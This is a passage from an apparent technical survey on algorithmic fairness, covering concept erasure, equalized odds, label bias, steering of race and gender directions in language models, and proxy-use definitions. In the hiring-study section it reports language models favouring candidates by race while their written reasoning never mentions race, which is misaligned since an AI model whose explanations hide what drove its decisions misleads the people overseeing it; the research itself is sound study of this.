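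Overall alignment reduced the gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, but none of the erasures was complete, so these results do not show that complete erasure would do the same. On the X-rays, the best probes still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Medium-strength overall alignment reduced the gaps to 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly, while a much stronger version left both at 0.05. One likely reason is that a little alignment offsets an existing disparity and more alignment overshoots. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from removing demographic information because their methods had failed to remove all of it.

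Intervening on the representation also reduces predictive performance more than intervening on the output. On the Dutch data, aligning only the final score overall gave almost the same fairness results as aligning the whole representation, but with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71.

### When base rates change

A model that satisfies demographic parity today can lose it without any change to the model. The distribution of H in group a is a mixture:

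P(H | A = a) = πₐ P(H | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − πₐ) P(H | Y = 0, A = a).

Overall independence requires the two groups' mixtures to match, and a change in either group's base rate changes the proportions in its mixture. The lender in the middle row of the earlier table approves 75% of group A's repayers and none of its defaulters. If a factory closes and the share of group A who would repay falls from 60% to 40%, the group's approval rate falls from 45% to 30%. Group B's approval rate stays at 45%, which leaves a 15-point gap.

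Outcome-conditional independence compares repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters across groups, so it still holds when base rates change, provided that repayers and defaulters in each group look the way they did before. Parikh and colleagues confirmed this by training models on data with equal base rates and testing them on populations with growing base-rate gaps. The demographic-parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with overall alignment. With outcome-conditional alignment, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03, but the demographic-parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

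Outcome-conditional independence has a drawback too, because it can remove information about how severe an outcome is. If the women in a hospital's data who have a disease tend to be sicker than the men who have it, making the two groups' representations match means giving some women the same representation as less severely ill men, which removes information a doctor would want. The same could happen with loans if "default" covers both a missed payment and a complete loss.

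### Leakage among people with the same outcome

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that the conflict also applies to linear erasers such as LEACE, which only make group averages equal. Suppose the two groups already have the same average representation within each outcome, m₁ for people with Y = 1 and m₀ for people with Y = 0. Then

E[H | A = a] = m₀ + πₐ(m₁ − m₀),

E[H | A = 1] − E[H | A = 0] = (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

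The overall difference between the groups equals the association between group and outcome, π₁ − π₀, multiplied by the task signal, m₁ − m₀. To bring this difference to zero when the base rates differ, a linear eraser must either remove the linear task signal or create a difference between the groups within at least one outcome.

In the lending example, suppose the average score depends only on the outcome, with repayers scoring 2 points higher than defaulters in both groups. Because 60% of group A and 30% of group B repay, group A's overall average is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points higher than group B's. An eraser that closes this gap while keeping repayers 2 points above defaulters in each group must lower group A's scores by 0.6 points relative to group B's. Repayers in group A then score 0.6 points lower on average than repayers in group B, and the same is true of defaulters, so the average score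 now depends on group even among people with the same outcome.

This effect appeared in a study of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The study is about privacy, and a chest tube is not a protected attribute, but the statistical problem is the same. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without.

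Representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, passed two common audits after LEACE was applied to them. A linear probe tested on the data used to fit LEACE did no better than guessing. On new patients, stronger probes recovered tube status with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still recover tube status with an AUROC of 0.771. The representations therefore revealed something about treatment beyond what the diagnosis implied, which an auditor relying on the first two tests might miss.

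| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE also made treated patients' collapsed lungs harder for a linear probe to detect. Before the edit, the probe ranked a treated case above an image with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube 95% of the time, compared with 89% for an untreated case. After the edit, the rates were 61% for treated cases and 81% for untreated ones. This is the same kind of penalty as the 0.6 points in the lending example.

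The proposed remedy, task-conditional LEACE, removes the average differences between patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis, instead of the overall difference. Fitting it requires examples labelled with both diagnosis and tube status, but applying it to new images requires neither label. With this edit, the linear probe lost 76% less accuracy than under LEACE, and about as much information about tubes leaked within each diagnosis. The edit keeps the association between tubes and pneumothorax by design, so an audit of overall leakage would wrongly rate it as the leakier of the two.

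Nonlinear probes could still detect the erased attribute after either edit. Task-conditional LEACE also has to estimate a direction from each diagnosis group separately, and only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without pneumothorax. In a second experiment, with 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, task-conditional LEACE had an advantage mainly when the paired attributes were strongly associated. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

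Another existing method uses each patient's known tube status to subtract the overall average difference between patients with and without a tube. Within diagnoses, this made tube status easier for nonlinear probes to recover, raising their AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the unedited representations.

### Equal approval rates with stronger encoding

A network can approve two groups at equal rates and still represent the attribute. To approve 45% of each group in the earlier example, a lender must reject some repayers from group A and accept some defaulters from group B, which requires knowing each applicant's group. Training a network to equalize its decisions can lead it to learn group membership for the same reason.

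Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, observed this in networks that classified photographs of faces. They trained each network to predict one attribute, such as whether a person was smiling, with a penalty for predicting it at unequal rates across a second attribute, such as gender. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could recover the second attribute from the network's last layer. In 71 of 72 pairs of attributes, recovery tended to improve as the penalty grew stronger, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. In networks that predicted whether human annotators had labelled a face "attractive", accuracy for gender rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

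To find out what the networks did with this information, Lohaus and colleagues trained another network with two outputs, one for the task, f(x), and one for gender, g(x). They combined the outputs as

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

and chose a₁ and a₂ to imitate a penalised network's decisions. The combination matched those decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random start. The penalised network was thus behaving as if it inferred each person's gender and adjusted the score accordingly.

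They then replaced each person's gender output with a typical value for the other gender. For the networks closest to demographic parity, this changed up to 30% of the "attractive" decisions. Retraining a network from a different random start changed about 7%. For "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the disparity only slightly, few decisions changed and the result was inconclusive.

The way a network comes close to demographic parity can therefore make it fail a counterfactual test. This also matters legally, because a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the US employment discrimination statute, forbids different cut-off scores for employment tests on the basis of race or sex. Lohaus and colleagues argue that some networks trained for parity do much the same thing. They found similar behaviour when they changed training labels to equalize the groups instead of using a penalty. They did not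 test methods that try to remove the attribute from the representation itself. Such methods should not show the effect in the last layer but could still show it in earlier ones.

### Does erasure still prevent shortcuts?

The strongest argument for erasure is that it stops a model from using group membership as a shortcut. A model trained to detect a disease in chest X-rays might learn that the disease is more common in one sex and rely too little on the lungs' appearance. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that medical imaging models do use demographic features in this way, and that altering chest X-rays and brain scans to disguise the patients' demographics improved fairness.

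*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) shows when this benefit is possible. For example, if skin colour adds nothing to the diagnosis of a skin lesion once a model has examined the lesion, an ideally trained model ignores skin colour and erasure has nothing to remove. If skin colour does improve the diagnosis on the training data, erasing it lowers accuracy on new data of the same kind. Erasure can remove something without reducing accuracy only if the link between skin colour and the recorded diagnosis weakens or disappears once the model is in use.

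They tested this on eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, in 660 training runs. When the test data resembled the training data, training networks to hide the attribute either made no difference or reduced accuracy. They then introduced biases into the training data for one group and tested the models on unbiased data.

Hiding the attribute helped the disadvantaged group when the researchers had corrupted its training images, so that the disease looked different in that group, and when the groups were easy to tell apart. It helped little when they had removed some of the group's cases or changed some of its labels. When the groups were hard to tell apart, hiding the attribute reduced accuracy for both, probably because the same features revealed both the attribute and the disease.

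These biases were artificial, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real ones are harder to study. A proper test needs unbiased data, and anyone who had such data could just train on it.

Shortcuts are only one cause of unfairness. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a direct test for shortcuts and reports cases in which a model was unfair for some other reason. Erasure would not have removed the unfairness in those cases.

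Parikh and colleagues accept part of the argument. Their unedited models encoded group membership more strongly than accurate prediction required, and outcome-conditional alignment removed much of the excess with little loss of accuracy. They recommend reducing demographic information to the minimum needed for accurate and fair prediction, a more modest goal than complete erasure.

### Biased labels

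Every result about equalized odds assumes that the recorded outcome, Y, is correct. Suppose 60% of each group repaid, but loan officers wrongly recorded half of group B's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are 60% and 30%, the same as in the earlier example. A model that reproduces the records perfectly approves every recorded repayer and no recorded defaulter in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it approves all of group A's actual repayers and only half of group B's.

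Demographic parity would expose the 30-point gap in approvals, but enforcing it would not fully repair the decisions. To approve 60% of group B, the lender has to accept the 30% recorded as repayers and another 30% from the remaining 70%. If the model cannot tell which of the remaining applicants are mislabelled, it picks among them at random:

| Model | Repayers approved, A | Repayers approved, B | Defaulters approved, A | Defaulters approved, B |
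|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Approves 60% of both groups | 100% | 71% | 0% | 43% |

The lender now approves the right number of people in group B but still chooses many of the wrong ones.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar limit in a lending simulation with biased labels. Fairness constraints that relied on the recorded outcome failed. Demographic parity corrected every disparity in one version of the simulation, but only because the bias shifted all the disadvantaged group's outcomes by the same amount. Withholding the protected attribute also worked, but only because the simulated data contained no proxies for it.

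*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and found that the group's true-positive rate fell. Changing the labels harmed fairness considerably more than including fewer people from the group did.

Biased labels can also make a model look fairer when it has become less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) trained models to outline regions of photographs and corrupted a growing share of one group's training outlines. As the share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in accuracy between the groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the corrupted outlines, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones. Detecting the increase required the correct outlines, which an auditor would not normally have.

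## Experiments that remove or steer race and gender inside language models

Deleting information about race from a network can make its decisions fairer only if the network was using that information. As noted earlier, a probe cannot show that it was.

### Information that is present but not used

Suppose a lender's network gives each applicant the score

score = r − max(0, g − 5)

and approves everyone who scores above zero. Here r measures ability to repay, and g is −1 for applicants with White names and +1 for applicants with Black names. A probe can read g perfectly, so information about race is present. But g never gets near 5, so the second term is always zero, and changing a name never changes a decision. The network does not use race for any real applicant.

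If a researcher adds 10 to g for a White applicant with r = 2, g rises from −1 to 9, the score falls from 2 to −2, and the approval becomes a denial. Subtracting 10 from anyone's g changes nothing. Steering can therefore expose a sensitivity that no real application would trigger and that may exist in only one direction. Swapping names on real applications is the test of whether the network uses race in practice.

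In real networks too, a probe can recover information that does not determine the output. In the gender-switching experiments on Llama-2-7B, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* found that adding a vector made the model favour words of the new gender in 92.6% of cases, even though new probes could still recover the original gender almost every time.

A direction that separates two sets of inputs may also be largely unrelated to the model's choices. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a model's average activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. The resulting direction was nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.016) to the one along which the model's preference between those answers changed fastest.

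### Hiring gaps that instructions did not stop

The strongest evidence for editing a model's internals comes from Karvonen and Marks. They gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, with names and pronouns that suggested the candidate was Black or White and male or female, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With short prompts, the racial gap in interview rates averaged 2 percentage points or less for each model.

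They then added text from Meta's careers page giving the company's name, locations and culture. The gap rose to 12 points in the open model Mistral Small 24B and to 10 points in Gemma-3 12B. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, leading commercial models at the time, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates, and the gender gaps, which were smaller, favoured women. One of the four instructions explicitly ruled out positive discrimination, but Gemini still favoured Black candidates by 11 points when given it.

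Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's page, which might have explained the direction of the bias, made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in the explanations. In one pair, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that skills from government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

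Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused résumés from this work to test seven models. They found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of Black and female candidates, mostly unmentioned in the models' reasoning. In many other cases, a model cited race or gender often enough that the researchers did not count the bias as hidden. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore catch some bias, but race may still have affected a decision when the reasoning does not mention it.

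These gaps may not be typical of newer models. Gao and colleagues found smaller racial gaps in their hiring study, and no significant gap by race or gender in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. But their prompts gave only the firm, job title, location and date, without the company descriptions that produced the larger gaps.

### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, the gentler alternative to ablation mentioned earlier. They estimated the race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, not from the résumés. At each layer, the method works as follows.

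1. Run the model on scenarios that differ in the attribute and average the activations for each group over all positions in the text. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each unit's difference by that unit's standard deviation. Scale the result to length one to obtain u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along u: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. For each new representation v, move its projection onto u to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

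For example, if the group averages are 3 and 1 along u, the midpoint is 2. Applicants at 2.7 and 0.8 both move to 2. Ordinary ablation would move both to 0, a value that later layers might rarely receive. Karvonen and Marks subtracted the corrections for race and gender together, at every layer and position.

After this edit, even a linear probe may still be able to detect the attribute. Linear guardedness requires the groups' average representations to be equal, but dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the difference of means, so the edit can leave those averages unequal. In the two-unit layer used earlier to explain erasure, a new probe would still be right 57% of the time after this edit, compared with 50% after deleting the difference of means. Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, which does not require erasing them.

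By that standard, the edit worked well. Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The table gives average interview rates for résumés with the Meta text, along with the drop in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU points lost |
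|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 3.7 |

The edit closed the gap differently across models. In Mistral, it lowered the acceptance rate for Black candidates and barely changed the rate for White candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised both groups' rates well above where either had started. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias. But removing a preference for one group does not explain why Gemma accepted more candidates from both, so the edit probably changed something besides race and gender.

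They also tested a cue that was absent from the scenarios used to find the directions. They replaced the names with membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the candidates from Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. After the edit, Mistral favoured the other candidates by 1.0 points and Gemma-3 12B favoured them by 2.2.

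This is good evidence that different cues to race share at least part of an internal representation, so an edit based on one cue can reduce bias triggered by another. It is not conclusive, because colleges also differ in prestige, and Morehouse is a men's college. Karvonen and Marks also report no comparison with edits along random directions. Such edits accounted for part of the improvement in one of Nguyen and Tan's experiments.

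### What average gaps leave out

The average gaps are small partly because larger gaps under individual instructions cancel out. With one instruction, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's preference for women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, it turned a half-point preference for women into a 3.2-point preference for men. The typical size of this model's gender gap, regardless of direction, fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. Some of this variation is chance, since each interview rate comes from about 220 decisions, but the individual gaps still matter because an employer would use one instruction, not the average of four.

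Even with a single prompt, an average gap can hide many changed decisions. In Gao and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but its decision differed between the two names in 15% of pairs, and most of these differences cancelled out in the average. Some may reflect the particular names rather than race, but a counterfactual test would count those as failures too.

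Li and colleagues found another way for an edit to look better than it is. They used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of its questions do not give enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is

score = (share answered with a person) × (2p − 1),

where p is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. A model can lower its score by answering less often, even if its preference for the stereotype stays the same.

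One experiment removed a direction associated with stereotyped answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. For questions about religion, the share that the model answered by picking a person fell from 85% to 49%, but the bias score only fell from 0.075 to 0.072 because the stereotype factor, 2p − 1, rose from about 0.09 to 0.15. On 1,500 test questions that did contain the answer, 21% of the model's answers changed to "unknown", which was wrong.

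Removing a random direction of the same size had no such effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the stereotyped preference fell in all six categories tested, with little change in how often the model answered. The same method can therefore reduce bias in one model and mainly make another answer less often. The change in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rates calls for similar caution, although interview decisions have no "unknown" option.

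Karvonen and Marks studied only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. They signalled race and gender through names, pronouns and colleges, but did not test other cues such as dialect. Results for one cue may not hold for another, since *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of cue can change the conclusion about whether a model is biased.

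### Equal mortgage decisions and a hidden difference

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied Gemma-3 12B, whose mortgage decisions already looked fair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a White or a Black person. The model approved 27.27% of those with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. Its confidence did not differ significantly by race either.

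The same model favoured Black candidates by 10 points in the hiring experiments with the Meta text. The mortgage applications were short lists of facts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no racial gap in this model with short prompts. Parity in one prompt format is therefore weak evidence of parity in another.

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for a hidden difference in the model's representation at the last token of each application. They subtracted the White-name version from the Black-name version and averaged the results over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses.

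The difference was about 1% of the size of the whole representation both at layer 24, where the growth began, and near the end of the network, so much of the growth may just reflect larger activations overall. The fall at the end may come from rescaling, which many models apply to their representations before producing an answer. Even if both explanations are right, information about the names was present while decisions were almost equal.

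Next, they tested whether a stronger version of the difference would affect decisions. They multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to individual applications, one layer at a time. At the highest strength, in layers 18 to 24, this reversed almost all of the 32 approvals the model had given to White names in a smaller sample. Other combinations of strength and layer produced few reversals.

| Original decision | Direction of the push | Observed result | Expected if the difference steadily lowers approval |
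|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, White name | Towards Black names | Almost all reversed | Reversed |
| Approve, Black name | Towards White names | Few reversed | Not reversed |
| Deny, White name | Towards Black names | Few reversed | Not reversed |
| Deny, Black name | Towards White names | Few reversed | Reversed |

Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as an asymmetric bias, but three of the four results are what you would expect if adding the difference made approval less likely and subtracting it made approval more likely. Only the last row needs further explanation. The network might respond to the signal in only one direction, as in the lending formula at the start of this section, or the denials might have been further from the cut-off than the approvals.

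They also took differences from late layers and inserted them at layer 24. These reversed decisions at lower multiples than layer 24's own difference did, which the researchers take as evidence that the late signal is not just noise. But the late differences were longer, so the same multiple made a larger change.

As a placebo test, they repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The differences were much smaller and reversed far fewer decisions, so changing a name does not by itself explain the main result. This comparison has a similar weakness, because multiplying a smaller difference by the same number produces a weaker intervention. A placebo matched for length, like the one Li and colleagues used, would separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

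The pattern partly carried over to other models. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also approved the two groups at similar rates while the internal differences between the groups grew across layers. In Qwen, steering worked mainly in later layers and on applications with Black names instead of White ones. In Llama, steering disrupted the model so much that the combined probability of the two permitted answers often fell below half. The direction of the asymmetry thus depends on the model, so an auditor could not assume it in advance.

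Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that someone with access to the model could deliberately undo the parity. This matters more to an auditor than the steering result, because steering at 40 times the natural strength does not resemble ordinary use. Their experiments show that Gemma-3 12B made equal decisions in the original mortgage test while still encoding race, but not that it discriminated in that test. Similarly, the face classifiers studied by Lohaus and colleagues reached similar rates while encoding gender more strongly.

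Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not help the researchers find the racial information. They used dictionaries of about 16,000 entries at four layers and looked for entries whose activity differed between Black and White names when the financial details were the same. None of the entries that differed most was recognisably connected with race. The information may be spread over many entries, or the dictionaries may have been too small. Karvonen and Marks did find entries related to race and gender in an exploratory analysis of hiring decisions. Models with more of these entries seemed to show more bias later, but Karvonen and Marks had tested few models and could not reliably predict which instructions would fail.

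It is also unclear which stage of training produces these patterns. Tripathy and Buckmann could not compare Gemma with its version before instruction tuning, because that version approved every application. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* compared models before and after tuning and found that hiring decisions were far more sensitive to demographic identity afterward. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that a model for images and text already weakened its internal female signal in late layers before tuning, and that tuning amplified this pattern. The tasks and models differ, so both accounts may be right.

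### Reducing stereotypes while keeping name recognition

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model could stop using race and gender as stereotypes while still recognising them. They had Gemma-2-9B label names by race or gender, which has a correct answer in their data, and label 41 occupations by race, gender or level of education. For the occupations, they measured how far the model's labels P departed from a reference distribution R:

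KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) log[P(c)/R(c)], summed over the labels c.

A value of zero means the two distributions match. For race and gender, the reference distribution gave each label an equal share. For education, it was the distribution in US labour statistics, so "bias" in that task means an unrealistic answer about a job's qualifications, not unequal treatment of a group.

The researchers chose which SAE entries to delete in two ways. One was to rank entries by their estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer, to find information the model uses. The other was to rank them by how closely their activity tracked a demographic label, to find information that is present whether or not the model uses it. They deleted up to 100 entries per layer. The table shows the results for entries chosen using the task of labelling names by race.

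| Entries deleted | Names labelled correctly | Racial skew across occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Largest effect on the answer | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Closest match to race labels | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Entries on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |

Deleting the entries with the largest effect cut the racial skew by 34%, and the model could still recognise almost all the names. Deleting the entries that tracked race most closely increased the skew by 24%. An auditor who deleted those entries and then certified the model would have approved a model with worse stereotypes than before.

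The entries whose removal helped responded to things like dates, numbers, scientific terms and programming code, and did not look demographic. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal or technical language with competence, and competence with particular groups. If so, a certificate based on the absence of recognisable race or gender entries would miss the features that matter. An entry that looks neutral could be a proxy, but it could also be part of how the model does the task.

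Some of their results favour the second possibility. Deleting high-effect entries made the output less fluent. A standard measure of how unpredictable the text is rose by 30% on average. For the race entries in the table, though, it rose by only 3.4%, so a general breakdown is unlikely to explain that improvement. In a separate test of sentences that contradict gender stereotypes, deleting the high-effect entries raised accuracy from 70% to 80%. Deleting any of the other three sets raised it to between 78% and 79%, so the method of choosing entries mattered little there.

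The improvement for gender stereotypes was much smaller, at 6%, and came almost entirely from reductions for cooks, chief executives and supervisors. Most of the other occupations did not change. For race, stereotypes weakened for engineers and sheriffs but grew stronger for janitors and carpenters.

Deleting the entries with the largest effect on the model's labels failed most clearly for education, where it increased the departure from real statistics by 75.5%. The model began to answer "Bachelor" for jobs that had previously received a mixture of labels. For teachers, the share of "Bachelor" labels rose from 75% to 100%. Deleting the entries that merely tracked education reduced the error by 31%, the opposite of the pattern for race.

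Edits aimed at one attribute also affected others. Deleting the entries with the largest effect on gender labels for occupations reduced gender stereotypes by only 3.5% and increased the education error by 34%. A certificate covering only the gender result would omit the larger change in education error.

In the results so far, the model wrote the label after each name or occupation. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label first, every deletion they tried for race increased racial stereotypes and made name recognition worse.

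### Why directions transferred in one study and not in another

Karvonen and Marks found their directions in artificial scenarios, and the directions also worked on real résumés, even with different companies and with colleges instead of names as the demographic signal. Nguyen and Tan's race subspace, found in admissions decisions, also worked on hiring decisions but failed when the applicant's profile was rewritten as a bulleted list. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could explain the contrast in their results.

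| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 to 3 billion |
| Groups | Black and White | Asian, Black, Latino and White |
| Source of the direction or subspace | Short scenarios about varied decisions | One prompt layout per task |
| Method | Difference between group averages | Search for a subspace that reproduces the effect of changing a name |
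| Dimensions edited | One for race and one for gender | 500 or 1,000 |
| Place of the edit | Every layer and position | One layer, at the last token |

The location of the edit is a plausible explanation. If a new layout changes where the model combines the name with the qualifications, an edit at one layer and position may miss that point, while an edit at every layer and position is more likely to cover it.

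The source of the direction may also matter. Averaging over varied scenarios tends to cancel features peculiar to any one of them. A search over hundreds of dimensions in a single layout can pick up features of that layout, because they help reproduce the model's answers there. This would explain why the subspace worked so much better in its original layout.

Larger models might also represent race more consistently, but size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Shan and Mueller's results reversed when the word order changed in a 9-billion-parameter model. However, their edits used SAE entries at particular tokens, so this comparison does not isolate size either.

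The tests of transfer varied in difficulty. Karvonen and Marks changed the company, the cue and the selectivity of the job, but every test was still a decision about whether to interview someone based on a résumé. Nguyen and Tan changed the instructions along with the layout, and the new instructions alone could have affected the result.

All of these explanations remain untested, because neither study changed one factor at a time. A follow-up experiment could restrict Karvonen and Marks's edit to the last token of a single layer, or apply it to the small Gemma model that Nguyen and Tan used, keeping the wording fixed and changing only the layout. If the restricted edit failed on the new layout and the full edit succeeded, the likely cause would be where the edit was applied.

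## Deciding which internal computations count as proxy use

Shan and Mueller reduced racial stereotypes by deleting sparse autoencoder features that did not appear to represent demographics. An auditor who found similar features in a hiring model would have to decide whether they stood in for race or were part of judging applicants. A certificate that rules out proxy use therefore has to define it.

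*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposes a definition of proxy use for auditors who can see inside a model. It treats the model as a program made up of smaller calculations. A calculation counts as proxy use if its result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing that result would often change the program's output.

### Measuring association and influence

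Comparing outcomes across groups can miss proxy use. In a version of an example from Datta and colleagues, postcodes reveal race perfectly in a town with equal numbers of Black and White residents, and half of each group is keen to borrow. A bank offers loans to keen applicants from White postcodes and to reluctant applicants from Black postcodes, who will probably turn them down. Half of each group receives an offer, but the program contains a test for White postcodes, and that test determines who gets one. In another of their examples, a bank uses postcodes to lend in one mostly White and one mostly Black area, but no step in its program separates the races.

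To examine a calculation, they split the program into p₁, the calculation under suspicion, and p₂, the rest of the program, which takes the result of p₁ as an input. If U is that result and A is the protected attribute, the association is

d(U, A) = 1 − [H(U | A) + H(A | U)] / H(U, A).

H(U | A) is the uncertainty about U that remains once A is known, H(A | U) is the reverse, and H(U, A) is the total uncertainty about both. The association is 0 if U and A are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The influence of p₁ is the chance that a person's outcome changes when someone else's result replaces their own:

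influence = P[p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′))],

where X and X′ are the inputs for two people chosen at random. A program has proxy use if any of its calculations has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

In the earlier postcode example, where the lender approves only the north, the postcode test has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 0.5. For the bank that disguises its use of race, the test has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5, even though the final decision has no association with race.

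The measure of association runs in both directions because a model's inputs, taken together, usually predict any protected attribute, so a one-way measure would flag almost every model. But a two-way measure can give a low score to a feature that reveals the group, if the feature has many possible values. In an example from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a gym has separate changing rooms for men and women, so a member's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex does not reveal the locker number. With 100 lockers in each room, the changing room has an association of 1 with sex, and the locker number only 0.13. A network's activations have far more possible values than the locker numbers, so their association can be close to zero however clearly they reveal the group, unless the auditor first sorts the values into a few ranges.

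### Why the definition depends on how the program is written

Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

1. A model that receives the attribute as an input and responds to it uses the attribute.
2. Replacing an input with a calculation that predicts it perfectly from the other inputs does not end the use.
3. Adding or removing an input that has no effect makes no difference.
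4. A model whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute does not use it.

A small example shows the conflict. Let y be a coin flip, let ⊕ give 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and let x = y ⊕ A. By the first requirement, a program that outputs x ⊕ A uses A. Since A always equals x ⊕ y, the program x ⊕ (x ⊕ y) must also use A, by the second requirement. But x ⊕ (x ⊕ y) always equals y, so x has no effect and the third requirement allows us to drop it. The remaining program outputs only the coin flip y, so by the fourth requirement it cannot use A.

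Their solution is to judge the program as written. Only the longer version contains a calculation that reproduces A, although both versions give the same outputs. This works for a short program but is awkward for a neural network, which people can divide into single neurons, directions or SAE entries. An auditor could find a proxy use with one division and none with another.

### Finding and repairing proxy uses

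The procedure has four steps.

1. List every expression in the program.
2. Calculate each one's association and influence, and flag those that reach both thresholds.
3. Have a person decide whether each flagged use is acceptable.
4. Replace part of the program with a constant to bring each unacceptable use below a threshold, choosing the replacement that costs the least accuracy. Repeat until no unacceptable use remains.

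A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), proves that the search finds every proxy use covered by the definition. Human judgement is still necessary because the definition also covers harmless cases. In an example from Tschantz, a test for the sickle-cell gene variant is associated with race, and a model uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. The test could exceed both thresholds, but its purpose is to detect the disease, not to stand in for race.

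Datta and colleagues tried the procedure on the Adult dataset, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as a loan approval. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree's first test was on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair left that test in place but replaced a test of education further down the tree with a constant. This greatly reduced the influence of relationship status and lowered the association between gender and the final decision.

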